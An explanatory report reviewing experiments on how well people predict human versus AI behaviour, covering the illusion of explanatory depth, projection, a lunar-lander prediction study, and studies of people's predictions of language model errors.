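# Do People Predict Other Humans' Goals Better Than They Predict AI Behavior?

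## The belief that people are easier to read than machines

People often predict other people's behavior, such as whether a colleague will finish on time or whether a seller is telling the truth about a car. They now make similar predictions about AI systems, especially language models, which are trained on text and answer questions and carry out tasks in words. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have started to measure how well people predict both humans and AI systems.

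In arguments about whom to trust, people often assume that they will notice a human going wrong sooner than they notice an AI system going wrong, because a human doctor or employee has motives that other humans recognize, whereas nobody can see into a machine. This may be true, but it would feel true even if it were false, because the sense of understanding another person comes easily and is rarely tested. There is solid evidence that people have this feeling, but it doesn't establish that they predict other humans better than they predict AI systems. The answer may depend on what they are trying to predict.

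### Four things to predict

In this report, the judge is the person making a prediction, and the target is the person or AI system whose behavior the judge is trying to predict. A judge can try to predict whether the target will succeed at something, which option it will choose, whether it is being honest, or what goal it is pursuing.

A person's success, choices, honesty and goals are not equally easy to predict. A passenger in a taxi may be nearly certain that the driver will get her to the station, but have no idea which streets he will take. If he says that the bridge is closed, she cannot check whether it is. If he then takes a longer route, he could equally well be avoiding traffic or running up the fare. So she can predict his success easily, his choices badly, and his honesty and goal hardly at all. A self-driving taxi would pose the same four problems, but their difficulty would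 differ. It might have a record of a million trips, which would make its success easier to predict than that of a driver she has never met. But if a message on its screen said that the bridge was closed, she would have no face to study for signs of dishonesty.

### Keeping score

Suppose a language model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Before each answer appears, a judge predicts whether it will be right or wrong. If 76 of her 100 predictions come true, her accuracy is 76%. The base rate is how common an outcome is in the group she is judging, so the base rate of right answers here is 80%. If she had said "right" every time, without reading the questions, she would have scored 80%. That score is the constant-guess baseline, the accuracy a judge would get by always predicting the more common outcome, and she fell four points short of it. Calibration is the match between how confident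 she is and how often she is right. If she was 90% sure of each prediction, she was overconfident by 14 points.

Baselines matter when comparing predictions about people and machines, because the two can succeed at very different rates. Suppose judges predict a person's successes with 75% accuracy and a machine's with 85%. The higher figure doesn't show that the machine is easier to read. If the person succeeds half the time and the machine succeeds 85% of the time, the judges beat the baseline of always guessing the more common outcome by 25 points for the person, but only match it for the machine.

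Projection means predicting a target by assuming that it resembles oneself, or people in general. For example, a judge might be able to answer only 50 of the 100 questions and expect the model to fail on the other 50. Because the model gets 80 right, it must answer at least 30 of those 50 correctly, so at least 30 of her predictions will be wrong.

### How well people think they understand

People demand more explanation from algorithms than from humans who make the same decision. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) showed this in *The Human Black-Box* with three experiments of about 200 online participants each. Within each experiment, participants read about the same decision, and only the decision-maker varied. A court judge or an algorithm rated a car thief's risk of re-offending, a recruiter or an algorithm screened video interviews, and a radiologist or an algorithm read medical scans.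 Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far the decision-maker should have to explain what information went into the decision and how much weight each piece carried. They demanded more explanation from the algorithm every time, with average ratings of 5.79 against 5.17 for the judge, 5.66 against 4.73 for the recruiter, and 5.77 against 5.43 for the radiologist. The effect sizes were 0.59, 0.73 and 0.36, measured as d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, psychologists treat a d of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

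Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms*, gave an innocent explanation for this. A court judge has come through a long and competitive career, and people may excuse her from explaining herself because they take that career as evidence of her competence. Bonezzi and colleagues thought people also excuse her because they believe they already know how she decides.

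To test that, they borrowed a method from the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil for detecting when people overrate their own understanding. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood how things like zippers and can openers work. They then had them write step-by-step explanations of a few of these, and later asked them to rate their understanding again. The ratings dropped, as people had overestimated how well they understood the devices until they had to explain them. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, and Rozenblit and Keil found that it was stronger for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals or procedures such as cooking pasta.

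Bonezzi and colleagues replaced the zipper with human and algorithmic decision-makers. In the parole story, they asked participants how well they understood how the court judge, or the algorithm, arrives at a defendant's risk of re-offending, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Participants were then asked to explain the process, writing "GAP" wherever they did not know a step, and to answer the same question again. Across parole decisions, scan readings and job interviews, participants claimed to understand the human better than the algorithm. Explaining lowered the ratings for both, but more for the human. In a later run of the scan story with 400 participants, the average rating fell from 4.17 to 3.11 for the radiologist and from 3.23 to 2.72 for the algorithm. The difference between the two falls had a d of 0.42.

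The final ratings for the radiologist and the algorithm did not differ reliably. The radiologist's ratings fell further because people began by claiming more about the radiologist, so the larger fall and the higher starting point are one finding.

Earlier experiments on medical decisions had found a similar result. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, ran five preregistered experiments with 2,699 participants (the researchers fixed their plans in public before collecting data). Their main example was skin cancer. Participants read that either a dermatologist or an algorithm would examine scans of their skin for cancerous lesions. They rated how well they understood the process, wrote an explanation of it, and then rated their understanding again (Boston University, *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based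 healthcare services*, 2020). Ratings fell significantly for the dermatologist but not for the algorithm. Participants had overestimated how well they understood the dermatologist, but were more or less right about how little they understood the algorithm.

Cadario and colleagues also found that the gap made people less willing to use an algorithmic provider, and that a short intervention could raise that willingness. For skin cancer, the intervention was a single diagram showing how the provider checks a mole's asymmetry, border, color and diameter. A sixth study moved from the laboratory to Google advertisements for a skin cancer app, and they report that explaining the algorithm helped there too.

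The pattern has also appeared in China. Gong, Tang and Peng (2024), in *The effect of subjective understanding on patients' trust in AI pharmacy intravenous admixture services*, asked 130 people about the preparation of intravenous drugs by a pharmacist or by a robot. After participants tried to explain the process, their rating for the pharmacist fell from 5.65 to 4.51, while their rating for the robot barely changed, from 3.30 to 3.27. Here the gap shrank by almost half but did not close. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether people do know more about pharmacists or whether one attempt at an explanation is not enough to remove the whole illusion.

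*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that explaining one thing also exposes the illusion of understanding unrelated things. In all of these experiments, some of the fall in rated understanding may therefore reflect a general drop in confidence, so the size of the fall is a poor measure of how far someone had overrated their grasp of radiologists in particular. The comparison between human and algorithm is less affected, since both groups had to write an explanation.

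People nonetheless see AI as more driven by reason than humans are. PublicPolicy.ie's *Does Interacting with AI Make Us Think More Rationally?*, which summarizes work by Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza (2026), reports that participants rated AI at 8.35 on a nine-point scale from "feeling" to "reason", and a typical human at 4.33. A decision-maker that relies on reason alone should, if anything, be easier to predict. People seem to believe that AI follows a logic they cannot understand.

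### Projection as the explanation

A radiologist can feel more familiar than an algorithm even to someone who has never read a scan. Bonezzi and colleagues propose that people imagine how they would do the task themselves and assume that the radiologist does much the same. In this account, people make that assumption less readily about an algorithm because it seems less like them. Two experiments, each with 400 participants, tested the explanation by interfering with one step of the proposed process.

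In the parole experiment, half the participants first read that ordinary people are quite good at telling whether a defendant will re-offend, and the other half read that ordinary people are very bad at it. If people understand the court judge by drawing on how they would judge the case themselves, then making them less confident in their own judgment should also make them feel they understand hers less. Participants who read that people are bad at the task did rate their understanding of the court judge lower, at 3.76, compared with 4.64 for those who read that people are good at it. The two groups' ratings for the algorithm were almost the same (3.99 and 3.96).

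The scan experiment tested the role of similarity instead. Before rating anything, some participants wrote down fundamental ways they differed from a radiologist or from an algorithm. Writing these differences down lowered felt understanding of the radiologist from 4.17 to 3.25 but had no reliable effect on the rating for the algorithm. The table shows how many points felt understanding fell on the seven-point scale after participants tried to explain the decision.

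| Condition | Fall for the human | Fall for the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parole: participants read that the task is easy | 1.38 | 0.72 |
| Parole: participants read that the task is hard | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| Scans: no prompt about differences | 1.06 | 0.51 |
| Scans: participants first listed differences | 0.36 | 0.65 |

In the second and fourth rows, felt understanding fell more for the algorithm than for the human, though neither difference is statistically reliable. The right-hand column shows that felt understanding of the algorithm fell in every condition, so people overrate their grasp of algorithms too, though by less. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak found in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* that merely believing an explanation of an algorithm was available gave people a false sense of understanding it, even when they never read the explanation.

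The parole result is fairly persuasive evidence of projection. The scan result is less persuasive, because someone who lists how she differs from a radiologist will probably think of medical school, and remembering that she never went would lower her sense of understanding without any projection.

A further experiment with 300 participants connected felt understanding to trust. People rated their understanding of a recruiter at 5.61, or 4.58 if they had just listed ways the recruiter differed from them, and their understanding of an algorithm at 4.09. Their trust in a rejection from each followed the same order, at 4.05, 3.63 and 2.88. In Bonezzi and colleagues' statistical model, felt understanding accounted for 0.44 of the 1.18-point gap in trust between the recruiter and the algorithm, leaving more than half of the gap unexplained. Bonezzi and colleagues also note that projection may lead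 some people to trust the algorithm more, because a person who feels some pull toward candidates of her own sex or ethnic background may expect the same of a recruiter.

How much less do people project onto machines? Hardly less at all, on the best numbers available. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, had 300 people make choices in nine small economic problems, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger, and then predict the average choice of an AI chatbot acting for a user. Another 300 made the same choices and predicted the average choice of the other participants. For each problem the researchers fitted a line:

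prediction = constant + ρ × (own choice − average choice)

The slope ρ measures projection onto the target. It is 0 if a person's own choice has no bearing on her prediction and 1 if each extra token she gives away raises her prediction by a full token. In the 100-token problem, ρ was 0.35 for the chatbot and 0.55 for other people, so someone who gave 20 tokens more than average would expect about 7 extra tokens from the chatbot and 11 from other people. This was the widest relative gap among the nine problems. On average, the slope for the chatbot was 0.87 times the slope for people, and in three problems it was larger.

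This finding suggests a limit to the idea that people project themselves onto other humans but not onto machines, which may hold less well for language models than it did for the algorithms of a few years earlier. It does not refute Bonezzi and colleagues, because their participants were thinking about how a decision is made, while the participants here were predicting the decision itself. The machines also differed, and people identify less with an algorithm that scores parole cases than with a chatbot.

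### Feeling able to predict, and predicting

In the experiments of Bonezzi and colleagues, participants rated their own understanding of how a human or an algorithm makes decisions, and then rated it again. By their own later judgment, they had first overrated their understanding, and more so for humans than for algorithms. But they were never asked to predict a decision, such as what a judge or an algorithm would do with a particular defendant's file. The results are therefore compatible with people predicting humans better than machines, equally well, or worse.

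Gong and colleagues came closest to checking people's sense of understanding against what they actually knew. They gave 130 other participants a three-question quiz on how the pharmacist or the robot prepares a drip, for example how many times it must check the prescription. Participants asked about the pharmacist rated their understanding clearly higher than those asked about the robot (5.24 versus 4.41). Their quiz scores, 1.14 and 0.95 out of 3, did not differ significantly, though a sample of 130 could easily miss a small difference. Each question had three possible answers, so blind guessing would average 1, and both groups knew next to nothing about the procedure. The quiz did not test whether participants could predict when the pharmacist would make a mistake.

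People can predict things they cannot explain. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* separates knowing how to operate a device from knowing how its parts produce what it does, and argues that people mistake one for the other. A person who pairs her phone with a wireless speaker can predict that music will come out even if she cannot explain short-range radio. Parole lawyers might likewise be able to predict the rulings of a judge they have watched for years without being able to explain them. Kandul and colleagues (2023) point out that one can also forecast an AI system's performance from its past accuracy without knowing how it works.

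However, people weigh such records differently depending on who or what they think produced them. *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* reports an experiment in which 900 participants saw identical sequences of hits and misses attributed to a human forecaster, an AI model or a random device. A better record raised participants' expectations most for the human, less for the AI model and least for the random device.

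*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) directly compared how predictable people find a machine with how well they predict it. In the study, 200 people predicted the output of a program that rates the sentiment of sentences, and reported how predictable they found it. There was almost no correlation between the two (0.05), although a statistical model that also accounted for trust, time spent and other factors did find a modest link. When the researchers added random noise to the program, people predicted it less accurately but found it just as predictable. Showing an explanation as a colored heatmap instead of a bar chart made the program seem more predictable without changing accuracy. Schuff and colleagues suspect that participants relied on their own reading of each sentence, which made the program seem familiar. If so, they were projecting again, this time onto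 a machine. The study didn't test predictions about people, so it doesn't show whether the feeling is a better guide to them, although people are also overconfident about acquaintances they know well.

Projection, or assuming that others will do what we would do, might still make people easier to predict than machines. Suppose that 70% of people would accept a certain offer, and that every judge predicts that the target will do as she would. Judges who would accept are right about a random stranger 70% of the time, and judges who would refuse are right 30% of the time. Their average accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. That is better than a coin flip, but worse than the 70% a judge would get by always predicting "accept". If the same judges predict a machine that accepts only 30% of such offers, their accuracy drops to 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%, which is worse than a coin flip.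 Projection works better with people in this example only because people resemble one another. The advantage would vanish if the machine accepted as often as people do.

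## Predicting whether a human or an AI pilot will land

If projection works because people resemble one another, it should work badly on a machine that does a familiar job in an unfamiliar way. An experiment from June 2022 comes close to testing this. In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) asked 119 students in Switzerland to predict whether a spaceship in a video game, flown by either a human or an AI, would land safely.

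### The landing game

In the game, lunar lander, the player fires a main engine and side engines to land a ship between two flags before time runs out. The game was new to most of the students, so each of them first played 30 rounds. On average, they landed only 10.5% of the time.

The students then watched recordings of other flights, 20 landed by a human and 20 by an AI. Each recording stopped at a random point between 50% and 75% of the way through, and the student predicted whether the landing would succeed. They got no feedback between predictions. At the end, the researchers drew one landing from each set and paid eight Swiss francs for each of the two that the student had predicted correctly. The students also guessed how many of each 20 they had got right, and earned a little more if they were close.

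The AI was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which means it started by firing its engines at random and improved over many games. Such networks usually land far more reliably than people, so the researchers balanced the recordings to make both pilots succeed 60% of the time. Some students could see on the screen whether a human or an AI was flying, and the others could not. The table shows how often each group predicted the landing correctly.

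| Pilot | Correct on successful landings | Correct on crashes | Correct overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human, named | 69.8% | 65.9% | 68.2% |
| AI, named | 61.6% | 54.2% | 58.6% |
| Human, not named | 65.6% | 66.2% | 65.8% |
| AI, not named | 58.6% | 57.5% | 58.2% |

The last column is a weighted average of the other two. For the named human, it is 0.6 × 69.8 + 0.4 × 65.9 = 68.2. Kandul and colleagues estimated the human's advantage at 9 points in a statistical model covering both conditions.

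Since 60% of the landings succeeded, a student who always predicted success would have scored 60%. The students beat that baseline by 6 to 8 points when predicting the human and fell short of it by one or two when predicting the AI. Kandul and colleagues instead compare the scores with a coin flip, which the students beat for both pilots. The shortfall for the AI is weak evidence, because the students made only 2,380 predictions about the AI in total, and sampling error on that many is about a point either way. It is safe to conclude only that they did no better than the baseline. They could hardly have known to guess success every time, because without feedback they had little way to discover that most landings succeeded, and their own practice rounds would have suggested that most failed.

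The students still picked up something from the AI's flying. When the AI was named, they predicted success for 61.6% of the landings that succeeded and 45.8% of those that crashed. When the human was named, the figures were 69.8% and 34.1%, a gap more than twice as wide. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses a score that makes such comparisons easier because it doesn't depend on how often the target succeeds. The score is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success received the higher confidence. If ties count as half, the students' predictions score 68% for the named human and 58% for the named AI, compared with 50% for random guessing.

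Kandul and colleagues wanted to know whether people can supervise an AI, and this difference in accuracy would matter to a supervisor. Suppose a supervisor watches 20 flights, 8 of which would crash if not stopped, and she stops every flight she expects to fail. If she were as accurate as these students, then with a human pilot she would prevent about 5.3 crashes and interrupt 3.6 good landings. With an AI pilot, she would prevent about 4.3 crashes and interrupt 4.6 good landings.

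She would also be unlikely to notice that she was doing worse with the AI. The students' guesses about their own scores did not differ between the two pilots. In the researchers' model, a typical student expected to be right about 61% of the time with either pilot, which was a little too low for the human and about right for the AI.

Students who had landed more often in their own 30 rounds were no better at predicting either pilot, though they expected to score about 2 points higher on their predictions for every 10 extra points of landing success. Few of the students could fly well, so the result may not hold for experts.

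### The label or the flying

In the unnamed condition, students didn't know who was flying, yet they still did 7.7 points worse at predicting the AI than the human. The gap was 9.6 points for students who knew. This is good evidence against the explanation that people think less carefully, or just differently, when they know a machine is involved. The label might account for the 1.9-point difference between the gaps, but not for most of either gap.

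Kandul and colleagues attribute the difference to how the pilots flew. The humans often steadied the ship over the middle of the screen and then came down between the flags. The AI tended to steer outside the flags first and then slide along the ground until it was between them, though nobody had taught it to do this. A student who has spent 30 rounds trying to hover can recognize a good hover but has no practice judging a slide.

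Students were worse at telling the AI's successful landings from its failed ones than they were with the human's, but they were no more pessimistic about the AI. When the pilots were named, students predicted success for about 55% of each pilot's landings. When the pilots weren't named, they predicted success for 52% of the AI's landings and 53% of the human's. The figures in the table don't fit the explanation that students saw the AI's ship off to one side and assumed it would fail.

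Another explanation, which the experiment can't exclude, is that a slide is harder to predict from half a recording because its outcome is settled later. If so, even someone who had watched the AI for years would struggle, and unfamiliarity would have little to do with it. Testing this would require showing the same clips to a judge who knew the AI's flying well, or giving them to a program trained to predict it.

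Research on robots offers a cleaner test, since the same robot can move in different ways. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, used a two-armed robot called HERB that reached for a bottle on a table. Participants looked at a picture of the robot in its starting position and imagined how the arm would move. They then watched three videos and picked the one that matched what they expected. Guessing at random would be right about a third of the time. One group saw the robot take short, efficient paths, and they picked its real movement 62% of the time. Another group saw the same robot reprogrammed to use its wrist less and its shoulder more, which is the opposite of how people reach, and they picked its real movement 34% of the time.

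The converse also seems to hold. *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way*, a 2017 review, describes an experiment in which Sciutti and colleagues showed people films of a human or a humanoid robot lifting an object and asked them how heavy the object was. When the robot's movements varied with the weight as a human's do, people judged the weight as accurately from the robot as from the human.

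The target's appearance may still matter a little. *Human but not robotic gaze facilitates action prediction* (Tidoni, Holle and colleagues, 2022) compared humans, humanoid robots and an object that didn't look human in six experiments. People worked out what a human was looking at or about to do faster than they did for a robot. But this is a difference in speed, whereas Kandul and colleagues measured accuracy.

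The human pilot may have been easier to predict because people seem to follow other beginners quite well. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), participants watched someone play a new game and predicted the next move. Their predictions gave the players' actual moves about as much probability as a computer model of how people approach new games did. The students in the landing experiment also had an advantage in predicting the human, because their 30 practice rounds were all flown by humans. Kandul and colleagues chose an unfamiliar game so that everyone would have the same exposure to it, but that exposure was mostly to the human way of flying.

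I would put most of the gap down to unfamiliar flying, with moderate confidence.

 The robot studies support that reading, and the unnamed condition rules out the main alternative.

It is less clear how far the result extends beyond this game. Kandul and colleagues told the students that the research team had trained one AI agent and one human operator, so the gap may reflect those particular pilots more than humans and AI in general. The AI was also a small network that could do only one thing, which makes it a poor stand-in for a language model, whose abilities are much wider and more uneven. And the students only had to predict success. They didn't have to infer the pilots' goal, because both were obviously trying to land.

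### Whether feedback helps

The students might have done better if someone had told them after each flight whether they were right. They would have learned that most landings succeeded, and could have reached 60% accuracy on the AI by always predicting success. They might also have learned what a good slide looks like.

Feedback helped a lot in an earlier study, *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018), which used a model that answers questions about pictures. Each of 280 online workers got a single question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 different images. Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly. Those without feedback were right 62.66% of the time, while always saying "correct" would have scored 58.29%. Those who got feedback on only the first 50 images scored about 13 points higher than workers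 without feedback, or roughly 76%, on the last 50.

The remaining workers had the harder job of predicting the model's exact answer. They got 21.27% right without feedback and 51.11% with it. Someone who always gave the model's most common answer to each question would have got 31.43% right, so without feedback the workers did worse than a constant guess, much as the students did with the AI pilot.

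The model had habits that people could learn quickly. It often answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed, and it answered "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" instead of a clock time. Each worker saw only one question, so 50 examples were plenty to spot the model's habit on it. *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), an earlier version of the study, mentions informal tests in which people's skill at predicting one such model carried over to another.

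Feedback helped much less in a strategy game. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), 124 students predicted which object an AI agent would attack next. They saw the right answer after each of 14 decisions, and some also saw explanations of the agent's choice. There was no evidence that any group improved with practice. Fourteen examples are far fewer than 50, and the situations kept changing. The agent also tended to go on suicide missions when its health was low, so a person who had just learned how it behaved when healthy would have had to start again.

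Dragan and Srinivasa's robot falls somewhere in between. The researchers showed participants 13 examples of the robot reaching for the bottle, without telling them the answers to the test. Accuracy rose from 62% to 77% for the efficient movements and from 34% to 48% for the odd ones. People who saw 21 examples did no better, and people who saw 29 did worse. Participants also often kept expecting the robot to move in the way they thought was sensible. When one of the test videos showed the efficient movement, 48% of those who had studied the odd robot picked it, and 43% picked what the robot really did.

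Even experts have this trouble. AlphaZero is a chess program that taught itself to play better than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) gave four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, positions in which the program plays in ways that people usually don't. In one position, a grandmaster moved his bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's position, then brought it back to the same square.

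The grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 positions. After studying its analysis of those positions, they found its move in 24 of 51 new ones. They were trying to find the best move rather than predict AlphaZero's, but the researchers counted only AlphaZero's choice as correct. The improvement is suggestive at best, because the study had four players and no comparison group, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the training may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. The scores may also understate what the players learned. According to *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one, perhaps out of habit.

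So people can learn to predict a machine when it behaves in simple ways and they see enough examples, but they learn less when its behavior is odd or keeps changing. It is unclear whether this training would close the gap with humans, because none of these studies gave people the same training on a human. Feedback might have improved the students' predictions of the human pilot just as much.

Familiarity with a robot's movements can also put people at risk. In their last experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa asked 16 people to stand as close to the real robot as they could without its arm hitting them. After watching videos of how it moved, the participants stood about seven inches closer than before, and half of them were then too close to be safe.

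## Judging from one answer whether the next will be right

The workers who learned to predict the picture-question model saw 50 of its answers to a single question. Most people who use a language model have less evidence. After a good answer to a chemistry problem, a user has to decide whether to trust the model with a question about metabolism or Japanese literature. People make the same kind of guess about each other, and they usually have a fair idea of which skills go together.

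In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people use a language model's answer to one question to predict whether it will get another right. Each judge first estimated the chance that a model would answer a particular question correctly, then saw how the model had done on a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections of test questions, on subjects ranging from law to logic puzzles. The survey, which never named a model, collected 18,972 before-and-after judgments.

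For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. To find pairs where they would, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict when people would change their minds. Its predictions suggest that people are more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer than after a right one, with average predicted chances of 46% and 32%.

### When mistakes are expensive

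Vafa and colleagues then asked which models people's expectations fit best. They scored each expectation with this formula:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the judge's estimated probability that it will, and α is how many times as much a wrong answer counts as a right one. A user who relies on the model only when she is at least 99% sure it is right has an α of 99, because 99 / (1 + 99) = 0.99. The researchers added up the scores and divided by the highest possible total.

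Suppose a model gets 8 of 10 questions right, and the judge gave each answer an 80% chance of being right. With α at 1, she scores 8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 = 6.8 out of 10, or 0.68. With α at 99, she scores 8 × 0.8 + 99 × 2 × 0.2 = 46 out of 206, or 0.22. Her score falls even though her confidence matched the model's success rate, because the two wrong answers now account for 198 of the 206 possible points and she gave each only a 20% chance of being wrong.

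When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models, at 0.569. At the 99% threshold it had the worst, at 0.379, while Alpaca, a much smaller and weaker model, had the best, at 0.392. BERT estimated the expectations in these scores from only the two questions and whether the model got the first one right. So people would trust GPT-4 too much either because its many right answers raised their expectations for everything else or because the questions it still got wrong looked easy to them.

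The ranking is fragile. At the 99% threshold, GPT-4 and Alpaca differ by about one point, based on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and GPT-4 still came first at a 90% threshold. The low scores of all eight models matter more. At the 99% threshold, the score is very nearly the average chance people gave a model of being wrong on the questions it got wrong, so they would have given both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of being right on those questions. In the example above, a judge who gave every question a 0% chance of being answered correctly would score 198 out of 206, or 0.96, which is better than people did by judging from one answer.

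### A small comparison with people

Vafa and colleagues also checked whether judges do better when the target is human. They used only two tasks, high school chemistry and logic puzzles about the order of three objects. Fifteen people supplied 300 answers, and language models answered questions from the same tasks. The judges knew that some answers came from people and some from AI systems, but not which. They saw one answer and estimated the chance that the same target would get another question right. The researchers sorted 585 pairs of questions by estimate (below 30%, from 30% to 70%, and above 70%) and compared the estimates with the results.

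The judges were better calibrated for people. People were wrong more often than the models when the judges expected a wrong answer, and right more often when they expected a right one. A difference in overall success rates can't explain both results, because whichever got more questions right overall would be right more often in both cases. Knowing whether a person or a model gave the answers can't explain them either, because the judges didn't know whose work they were judging, like the students who watched unnamed pilots in the landing experiment.

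But this is very little data. If the 585 pairs were spread evenly, each band of confidence would contain 195, and fewer once people and models are separated. All the human answers came from the same 15 people, so one or two unusual test-takers could have changed the result. Vafa and colleagues limit the finding to these questions, models and survey-takers.

### Hard for people, hard for the machine

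A larger experiment found a similar result. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) took 414 multiple-choice math problems from international school tests, ranging from fourth grade to high school, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, and its failure rate was about the same on problems people found easy as on those they found hard.

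Then 222 people predicted how a randomly chosen person had done on ten of the problems, and 911 others predicted how ChatGPT had done. They tried each problem themselves first and earned more for accurate predictions.

| | Random person | ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average expected success | 64% | 80% |
| Expected success on the easiest problems | about 85% | about 90% |
| Actual success on the easiest problems | about 95% | about 80% |
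| Expected success on the hardest problems | about 30% | about 65% |
| Actual success on the hardest problems | about 21% | about 80% |
| Rise in actual success for each 10-point rise in expectation | 5.8 points | 0.6 points |

People estimated almost correctly how many problems ChatGPT would solve, but could barely predict which ones. They expected it to struggle with the problems people struggle with, but it didn't. Dreyfuss and Raux call this expectation human projection. It differs slightly from the projection in the landing and parole experiments, because someone can project human difficulty onto a machine without thinking of their own abilities.

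The last row of the table is the fairest comparison of accuracy. Dreyfuss and Raux also report that expectations accounted for 39% of the variation in human performance but only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's. Those figures exaggerate the gap, because the human results are averages over many people, whereas ChatGPT's are individual right or wrong answers, which are much noisier. That noise doesn't flatten the slope in the table, which is still nearly ten times as steep for humans.

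This is good evidence that people predicted other people better than they predicted that version of ChatGPT on those problems, but weaker evidence about AI in general. How hard people found a problem was unrelated to whether ChatGPT got it wrong, so judges who relied on difficulty could not predict its mistakes. Two other models of the time did worse on problems that people found harder, Google's Bard significantly and GPT-4 slightly, but difficulty explained very little of either model's performance.

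### What an easy mistake reveals

Projection also affects what people learn from a mistake. A teacher might have a new pupil who is equally likely to be strong or weak at math. Strong pupils miss an easy question 1% of the time and a hard one 60% of the time. Weak pupils miss the easy question 20% of the time and the hard one 90% of the time. If the pupil misses the hard question, the chance that he is strong falls from 50% to 40%, since strong pupils often miss it too. If he misses the easy one instead, the chance falls to about 5%, because weak pupils miss it 20 times as often as strong ones.

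An easy mistake is weaker evidence when it comes from a language model whose mistakes have nothing to do with human difficulty. Say a good model fails on 10% of questions and a poor one on 30%, whether the questions are easy or hard. If the two are equally likely at first, any mistake lowers the chance that the model is the good one from 50% to 25%, whether or not a child could have answered the question. A teacher who reacts to the model's easy mistake as she would to the pupil's will be far too pessimistic about its other answers, including those to hard problems it could have solved for her.

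People do react to models partly in this way. In another part of the experiment, participants predicted whether ChatGPT or a human would solve a hard problem, learned how that target had done on a different problem, and predicted again. Dreyfuss and Raux estimate that failing a problem that 9% of people miss lowered confidence in ChatGPT by about 5 points more than failing one that 77% miss. For a human target, the difference was about 11 points. For both targets, success on a hard problem also raised expectations more than success on an easy one.

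Dreyfuss and Raux describe the degree of projection with a number between 0 and 1, written λ:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

If 90% of people miss a problem and the model has a 20% chance of missing it, a judge with a λ of 0.5 weights the two equally and treats the problem's difficulty as 55%. As problems got harder, expectations fell about half as fast for ChatGPT as for people, which suggests a λ well below 1. But the slower fall could also reflect a belief that machines are better at math. Among the tenth of judges who were most optimistic about human performance, expectations for people fell almost exactly as fast as expectations for ChatGPT did.

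### Learning from 60 results

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people would give up projection if they saw more results. They had 117 participants assign 60 math problems, one at a time, to either a random person or an AI, and showed them each time whether their pick had solved it. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants then chose who would do ten more problems of each kind. The best plan was to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones, which would solve an average of 14.4 out of 20, compared with 13.2 if the AI did them all.

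Making the AI seem human made people worse at using it. Half the participants met it as "Morgan", with a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other half met it as a "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI everything and 55% used the best plan, compared with 15% and 73% in the black-box group.

The researchers had picked the success rates to make over-reliance likely, and people who made the mistake lost only about one problem in 20. In an earlier round, 309 participants also over-relied less on the black box, but they were no more likely to choose the best plan with it. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants hadn't realized which problems people find hard, so they added school levels to the descriptions in the second round.

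The participants did learn about the AI. The Morgan group first expected it to solve 89% of the easy problems and 79% of the hard ones. After practice, they expected 71% and 70%, close to the true 66% for both. They learned less about people. Their estimate of people's success on the hard problems fell only from 53% to 48%, still more than twice the true rate. They had given most of the hard problems to Morgan, so they saw few people attempt them. Still, they ended up with a more accurate view of a machine than of other humans, at least for one broad class of problems.

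### Strange mistakes

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested projection on parents, using Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions on the website ParentData. The 905 participants each read five real exchanges. The first three answers were useful and were the same for everyone. The last two were useless, but one group saw mistakes that a reasonable person might have made, while the other saw stranger ones. For example, if a parent asked which car seat to buy, the first group might see advice on where in the car to install it, and the second might see advice on brands of baby food.

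Confidence in the chatbot fell 80% further among parents who saw the strange mistakes than in the other group, and trust fell 75% further. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a list of articles, 39% of those who saw the strange mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the other group. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) used it. With so few users, this difference is much less reliable than the difference in link choices.

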